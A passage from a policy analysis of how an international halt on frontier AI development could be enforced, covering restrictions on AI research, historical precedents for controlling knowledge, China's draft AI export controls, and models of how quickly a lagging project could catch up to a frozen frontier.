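| People whom the head of one Amazon AI laboratory would trust with a huge compute budget | Under 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
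| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is based on the contributors named for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Those lists add up to 2,708, and Scher and colleagues raised the total to allow for companies that don't publish one. Governments could realistically interview 5,000 people and keep track of where they work. They could also pay these researchers to do other work. In 1994, the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. A similar programme for 5,000 AI researchers would cost $5 billion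 a year at $1 million per person.

Testing ideas at scale also makes research easier for intelligence agencies to detect, because it takes more chips, more electricity and usually more staff, any of which could reveal it.

Scher expects only 1% to 10% of the research effort to remain, because most researchers and investors would probably obey the law. The estimate has a weak basis, since it relies on general ideas about why people obey the law rather than data from a research field that governments had banned. Scher calls it speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is.

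Even if the estimate is right, progress might not slow in proportion to the drop in research effort. Suppose that before the ban, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and that effort then drops to a tenth. If the speed of research is proportional to effort, efficiency still improves by a factor of 3^0.1 a year, or about 12%. But speed might fall less than effort, because the remaining researchers would duplicate less of each other's work and might be better than average. If speed varies with the square root of effort, efficiency improves by about 42% a year. Over ten years, the total gain is threefold in the first case and about 32-fold in the second.

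Criminal law also does little to restrain a government that breaks its own agreement, because the government can protect its scientists from prosecution, pay them well and keep their work secret. A ban would probably shrink the open research community much more than it would shrink a determined state project.

### What would make it harder

Barnett found that researchers with no more than eight H100s could have produced about half of the innovations he studied. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own one twice as large, so an inspector who found the smaller cluster would still have to prove what the owner had done with it. A search might turn up notes and experiment logs, since research is difficult to do without writing things down, but inspectors would first have to know where to search.

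The draft allows up to twenty inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. That might be enough to cover suspected data centres, but not every office that could hold a few servers. Each inspection also needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States and China, the two countries best able to run a covert project, both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft explicitly allows.

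A ban could not take back ideas that researchers have already published. Governments could still protect unpublished methods and private training data, which might limit outsiders to what the open research community knows. Scher guesses that the open community's knowledge is several months behind the frontier. But methods leak easily, so this protection would at best delay a covert project at the start.

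AI systems that can do research would weaken enforcement most. Whistleblower rewards, interviews and undercover recruiters all depend on people. A project that used copies of a model for most of its work would employ very few people who could be caught or have second thoughts, so the five thousand names would be much less useful.

Companies could screen what users ask their models to do, as many already do for weapons and cyberattacks, and inspectors could allow declared chips to run only approved models. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people as closely. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so screening would have to cover nearly all chips to give much assurance. The closest precedent for restricting chips to approved models is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a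 poor record.

Another proposal would prevent new models from becoming good at AI research. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research skill. But nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and the rule would come too late for capable models whose parameters are already public.

### How earlier controls on knowledge worked

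Scher and colleagues cite several cases in which governments restricted dangerous knowledge. These cases show that such restrictions are legally and politically possible, but the restrictions had mixed results.

Nuclear secrecy was the strictest limit on research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, helped by spies in the wartime American project. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret information to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, probably more because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make than because bomb designs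 are secret.

Chips, like plutonium, are difficult to make, which supports using them as the main barrier. But a bomb needs a physical minimum of plutonium, and that amount does not shrink severalfold every year. Nuclear inspectors can therefore tolerate a good deal of public knowledge about bombs. In AI, new knowledge reduces the number of chips a project needs, so chip controls depend more on controlling research than plutonium controls do.

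The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid an inventor to publish, disclose or use an invention described in a patent application. They have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. But inventors can avoid this check by not applying for a patent. An AI developer can keep a new training method as a trade secret or post it online the day it works, so a similar law would miss most important advances.

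Cryptography is a closer comparison, because it also consists of mathematics and code that people can copy for free. Until 1996, the United States classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. American companies complied, and often sold weaker encryption abroad. But academics had published the principles of public-key cryptography in 1976, and after the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, copies soon spread to other countries over the internet. The controls held back commercial products for years but did not keep strong encryption from people who wanted it, and a covert AI project is more like those people than like a software company.

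Chemical weapons inspections have a better record, partly because they deal with physical things. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare relevant activities and admit inspectors, who can examine records and interview staff. By 2023, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The convention has been less successful with undeclared weapons. The treaty organisation's own investigators concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Members can also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which that country cannot refuse. No member has ever requested one, so the tool that would be most useful against a hidden AI laboratory remains untested.

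Intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency uncover undeclared nuclear work in Iran, and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. This fits Scher's view that intelligence and whistleblowers would be the best way to find covert AI projects. But finding a violation helps only if other countries are willing and able to stop it. North Korea refused the inspection and eventually built nuclear weapons.

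Scientists have occasionally limited their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out certain experiments with dangerous pathogens. They gave up only a few experiments and could continue the rest of their work, whereas a halt would require AI researchers to give up their field's main goal, perhaps for decades.

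Negotiators have also left activities they couldn't verify out of treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A research agreement could similarly cover only experiments that use enough compute to be detected. It would be easier to verify and less intrusive than an agreement covering all experiments, but it would leave small experiments legal, including the kind that produced the Transformer.

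### China's draft export controls

China is trying to limit exports of some AI knowledge. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026 and invited public comments until 15 November. Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, before the final rules took effect.

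The draft would ban the export of some technologies, such as AI methods for generating and altering malicious software. Exporting others, including AI methods for finding software vulnerabilities, would require a licence. The core technology of a large model would also need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and websites.

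*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control among the commerce ministry's stated aims. But the draft exempts anything already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Developers who want to release other restricted technology openly would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied.

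The exemption for open models covers some of China's strongest systems. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for a Chinese magazine, 荣 (2026) points out that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. All three have open versions, which the new rules would hardly affect. ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would not be exempt. A state trying to conceal dangerous methods would instead treat open release as the most serious kind of export.

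Early practice has been equally permissive. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary linked to China's state broadcaster, says the rules manage the export of technology, not the technology itself. It reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered, released technology as open source and licensed it abroad.

China has been stricter about the sale of whole companies. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it would remain independent. Rong thinks the case helped bring about the new controls. A government can evidently stop a large, public transaction even after the staff have left the country, but it would find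 it much harder to stop two researchers from privately discussing a training method.

The draft would also loosen as technology advanced. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promises to remove outdated technologies from the list, and the top-ten criterion would drop each model once ten better ones exist. That makes sense for a country protecting a commercial lead, but a halt would need limits that tighten over time, because an old capability becomes a greater risk as it gets cheaper to reproduce.

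### Free speech, open science and surveillance

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching AI research would face a constitutional challenge, since the First Amendment strongly protects both activities. In the nearest precedent, the government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government can declare a private person's ideas secret. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that export licensing rules for encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but the court later withdrew the opinion.

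Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and suggest that governments start by controlling funding and publication. Funding controls are legally safer, since a government has more freedom to decide what it pays for than what people may say, but they would have less effect on companies that pay for their own research. If a court struck down the publication rules, the United States could be unable to carry out an agreement that China was still enforcing.

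Scientists raise a more practical objection that reviewers would often guess wrong. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict. A reviewer afraid of missing a dangerous idea will block many harmless ones, including work on making AI safe, and a researcher may avoid a whole subject to be sure of staying within the limits. In response, Scher proposes that software do most of the screening, which would be much faster than the ethics reviews that medical researchers go through. That would shorten the delays but would not make the effects of a discovery easier to predict.

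Plan A argues for publishing nearly all research, partly because openness can also improve safety. 玉渊谭天 makes a related argument for open models. It says that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing it for dangers takes far fewer, so many more people can check it once its parameters are public. Under a halt, people could still study models that are already public, but they could not check officials' decisions about methods that had to stay secret.

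Scher also warns that governments might abuse the powers needed to watch researchers, using them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that inspectors might leak secrets. As fairly simple safeguards, a researcher's home country could observe interviews by foreign inspectors, and an international judge could approve searches. Scher and colleagues also propose defining the new powers narrowly and having several countries control them. These safeguards would help against foreign inspectors who went too far, but they would do less for a researcher whose own government was misusing the system, particularly in a country without independent courts.

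Whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk and are among the measures governments could introduce soonest. Software on researchers' work computers and supervised offices without personal phones would be far more intrusive. As long as frontier research needs rare skills and a lot of hardware, governments could confine this surveillance to a few thousand people. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell to what an ordinary computer can provide, they would have to either monitor millions of people or accept that they could no longer enforce the ban.

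## How long a stopped frontier would stay out of reach

The catch-up rate and a follower's computing power together give a rough date by which the follower could match the frozen frontier. Let F be the training compute of the best model before the halt, C the most compute the follower can put into one training run, and G = F / C the gap between them. If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, matching the frontier takes F / a^t operations after t years. The follower can afford this once it has fallen to C:

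F / a^T = C

T = ln(G) / ln(a)

This is Carlsmith's formula with a yearly rate in place of a halving time. If G is 1 or less, the follower already has enough compute and T is zero.

### A worked example

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip has a top speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half that at 16 bits. The table assumes that followers train at 16 bits and get 40% of the chip's top speed.

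| Follower | Compute for one run | T at 3-fold a year | T at 10-fold | T at 20-fold | T at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for a year | 10^23 | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 H100s for a month | 10^24 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 H100s for a month | 10^25 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 500,000 H100s for four months | 2 × 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

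MIRI's draft treaty assumes the threefold rate, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, and the two highest rates come from Scher. The wait depends more on which rate is used than on how much compute the follower has. A developer with 1,000 H100s at threefold a year waits longer than one with eight H100s at tenfold, even though the first developer has ten times as much compute for its run.

T is when the follower could start a successful run, so the time to finish also includes the run itself. With a fixed set of chips, a follower can start early and train for a long time, or wait for better methods and train for less. The wait and the run together are shortest when the run lasts 1 / ln(a) years, which is about 11 months if methods improve threefold a year and three months if they improve 60-fold. The owner of eight H100s would finish after almost nine years at the lower rate and after about two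 years and eight months at the higher one.

A follower limited by money also gains from cheaper chips. Its yearly gain is *a*, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, multiplied by the rise in hardware price-performance, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. A company that could afford a five-hundredth of the frontier's training compute would then catch up in 4.2 years instead of 5.7 if *a* is 3, and in 2.3 years instead of 2.7 if *a* is 10. If governments stopped chip production, chip prices would probably rise, and the hardware multiplier could fall below 1.

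The last row is the covert project in the AI 2040 scenario. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month without any improvement in methods. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar calculation for the biggest legal site at the end of 2025, which could do more than 20 runs a month the size of GPT-4's (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP). By the same method as in the table, the covert project could do about 25 such runs a month. If a halt began in late 2026, the project would be smaller, but 200,000 H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project's median share of the present stock, would still be enough to repeat Grok 4's run in two and a half months. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could repeat it in about five months, if its chips were as efficient in practice as H100s.

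Lack of compute therefore wouldn't stop a state project of this size from matching Grok 4. The project might lack training data, skilled staff or the details of xAI's methods, and working out those methods would take experiments. Most of the compute that AI companies use for research goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But even if the project used nine-tenths of a year's compute on experiments, the remaining tenth would be enough for a training run slightly larger than Grok 4's.

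The formula can also be used to calculate how little compute smaller followers could be allowed. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls threefold a year, governments would have to hold every follower below 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP per run to keep that capability out of reach for ten years. That is just under the amount anyone could use without permission under MIRI's draft. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the limit would be 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 performs in about two minutes.

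### The largest run and the cheapest run

Grok 4 is a poor starting point in one respect, because xAI used far more compute than the capability required. It scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six and a half months later, scores 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly one eighty-sixth as much as Grok 4. The two scores are too close to say which model is better. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but an error of several-fold would not remove the difference in compute.

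Measured from Kimi K2.5, G is only 5.8 for a follower with 10^24 FLOP. Starting in January 2026, the follower would need about 19 months to close that gap if the compute required fell threefold a year. If it fell tenfold a year, the follower would need about nine months, so a model trained at MIRI's proposed cap could match Grok 4 by November 2026. Some of Kimi K2.5's saving in compute may have come from learning from stronger models, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of training on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. A covert project could do the same with any model still in use when the halt began.

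Grok 4 is also no longer at the frontier. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score, about 159, and Epoch AI has no estimate of its training compute. So outsiders can't calculate G for the models that a halt today would freeze. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. That growth would add 2.1 years to each of the threefold figures for the three smaller followers and one year to the tenfold figures. But it would add nothing if the newest models could have been trained with a small fraction of the compute, as Grok 4 could have been.

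### If research slowed down

All these dates assume that the catch-up rate stays the same after the halt begins. If a research ban instead cut the speed of progress to a tenth, ln(a) would also fall to a tenth. The follower with 10^24 FLOP would then need 57 years to match Grok 4, instead of the 5.7 years it would need at the original threefold rate.

The 57-year figure assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to research effort and that a tenth of the effort remains, the top of Scher's range. If speed varies with the square root of effort, the wait is 18 years. A single discovery would also shorten the wait by much more in a slow field. Another advance like the Transformer, with its 7.2-fold saving, would take 1.8 years off the wait if progress were threefold a year, but 18 years off the 57-year wait.

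Whitfill and colleagues' equation gives another answer, for a halt in which researchers' experimental compute stops growing and efficiency gains shrink over time. Solving it for the date at which efficiency has risen by a factor of G gives

T = (G^β − 1) / (β × g)

where β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find and g is the growth rate of efficiency at the start, 1.25 on their estimate.

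| Research after the halt | T for a gap of 500 (from Grok 4) | T for a gap of 5.8 (from Kimi K2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at threefold a year | 5.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Effort falls to a tenth, speed to its square root | 18 years | 5.1 years |
| Effort and speed both fall to a tenth | 57 years | 16 years |
| Experimental compute frozen, β = 0.5 | 34 years | 2.3 years |
| Experimental compute frozen, β = 1 | 400 years | 3.8 years |

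The 400-year figure is not a literal forecast, because the equation leaves out AI researchers, new kinds of AI and any way to make progress without more experiments. The simple formula assumes a constant threefold rate, so every tenfold cut in a follower's compute adds the same 2.1 years. In the bottom two rows, where progress keeps slowing, each further cut adds more years than the one before. With β at 1, a tenfold cut makes a long wait about ten times longer. If progress does slow this way, chip controls would delay a follower far more than Carlsmith's calculation suggests, provided the follower starts a long way behind.

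In the right-hand column, a follower whose compute falls short by only a factor of 5.8 catches up within four years in both frozen-compute cases, because it needs only the early gains, which come before research has slowed much. A halt can therefore look very durable or quite short, depending on whether the frontier models were trained efficiently, which outsiders can't observe.

### How far behind followers are now

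Companies that already trail the frontier offer a check on these calculations. The easiest to study are developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies with much less compute than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

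Despite this, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on the Capabilities Index by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the four-month gap becomes six months.

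Other tests give somewhat longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This difference suggests that developers of open models tune them more closely to well-known benchmarks. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

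Cyberattack skills matter more for a halt than average scores do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, and on longer ones as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. GLM-5.2 was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, still considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible because models now become much more capable in half a year.

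A covert project could start from such open models, so at first it would lack only the capabilities that closed models had gained in roughly the last half-year. Some people could already do serious harm with the open models. In one Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

### Why a moving frontier is different

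A follower six months behind a moving frontier might not catch up within six months if the frontier stopped. Today's followers use more compute each year as well as better methods, but a covert project might be stuck with the chips it had hidden.

Suppose the follower always has 1/R of the leader's training compute, and both grow by a factor of k each year. A follower that is L years behind is repeating a capability the leader reached when its own training runs were smaller by a factor of k^L. Since then, better methods have also cut the compute needed by a factor of a^L. The lag settles where these two gains make up for the follower's smaller budget:

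(a × k)^L = R

L = ln(R) / ln(a × k)

When the leader halts and the follower's chips are fixed, k drops out and the time becomes ln(R) / ln(a). The table assumes that the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and sets k at fivefold a year, Epoch AI's figure for the growth of frontier training runs.

| Catch-up rate | Lag behind a moving frontier | Time to catch a frozen frontier |
|---|---|---|
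| 3-fold a year | 10 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

The observed lags of roughly four to ten months fit every row, so they don't show how fast compute needs fall. But a lag of six or seven months would fit a rate of 10- to 20-fold better than threefold. The main uncertainty is k. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If k is close to 1, the two times are nearly equal, and the observed lag is a better guide to how long a stopped frontier would stay out of reach.

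Open developers' own training runs hardly grew in 2025, which makes them a rough stand-in for a follower with a fixed number of chips. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 133 on the Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released a year later, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 146. That 13-point rise nearly matches the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. But nine of those points came in the first five months, when DeepSeek taught its models to reason at length, something OpenAI had already shown was possible. Over the next six months, DeepSeek's score rose by only about four points.

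Followers depend on this kind of help. Epoch AI considers three ways in which a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. It could make discoveries faster, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. It could copy the leaders' discoveries, as a small academic team did when it nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Or it could train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which Epoch AI guesses may cut the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten. Only the first would let a follower overtake the leaders, and if the frontier stopped, there would be no new discoveries to copy or new frontier models to train on.

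Training on a stronger model's outputs also works less well for very small models. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Someone with eight H100s would therefore have trouble matching a frontier model this way, even if the average catch-up rate stayed high.

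### Gan's model of a shrinking warning time

The effect of losing the leader's help is central to Gan's model of a pause between two rival countries. It measures capability directly instead of converting everything into training compute. If L is now the leader's capability and B the follower's, the follower advances at a speed of

dB/dt = r + δ × (L − B)

The first term, r, is the follower's own research, which speeds up as the follower gets more compute and better models. The second is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. In Gan's main example, δ is about 10.6%, and diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

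Diffusion is strong while the gap is wide and fades as it closes. If the leader halts with a lead of D and r stays constant, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δD / r) / δ

months. When diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's speed, this is twice as long as its original lag. When it provides none, the two are equal. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a halted leader in the main example. The 12 months are an input, however. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and chose the strength of diffusion to fit them.

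Gan then considers what happens if both countries stop and one later cheats. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after a two-year pause the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up, down from 12. The other country has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

Whether this deters cheating depends on what each outcome is worth. In Gan's example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the cheater is caught in time, both countries go back to racing. Let p be the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

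2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be at least 32%. The shorter the follower's catch-up time, the more intensive monitoring has to be to reach that chance. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from avoiding a race.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Detection rate needed per month | Would both countries pay for it? |
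|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | No |

The countries would pay for a rate of at most about 5.6% a month, which is enough only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, it takes less time than that. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause is left for a cheater to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

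A government would probably want better protection than this. At a 32% chance of detection, a secret advance still succeeds about two times in three, and the threat deters cheating only because cheating isn't worthwhile on average. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take a detection rate of about 19% a month at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for.

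The dates also depend on numbers that Gan assumed, and there is no evidence for the values the countries place on each outcome or for the cost of monitoring. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. A two-month delay in responding moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Gan also assumes that passing the frozen frontier gives the cheater a decisive advantage. Yet in the main example, a leader that waits out the full three years still reaches the next major milestone first.

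Compute in this model doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. The world's chip stock has grown more slowly, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. More importantly, the follower's catch-up time shrinks in the model only because compute keeps growing. If a halt stopped chip production and each country's stock stayed the same, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months. But better methods could also shorten it if they let a secret project do more research with the same chips. If the amount of research possible with those chips tripled each year, the effect would be the same as compute doubling about every seven and a half months.

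Gan's results also suggest that different controls help at different times. At the start of the pause, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Compute growth has a larger effect on how long the agreement lasts. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last workable date would again move from month 18.9 to month 10.9.
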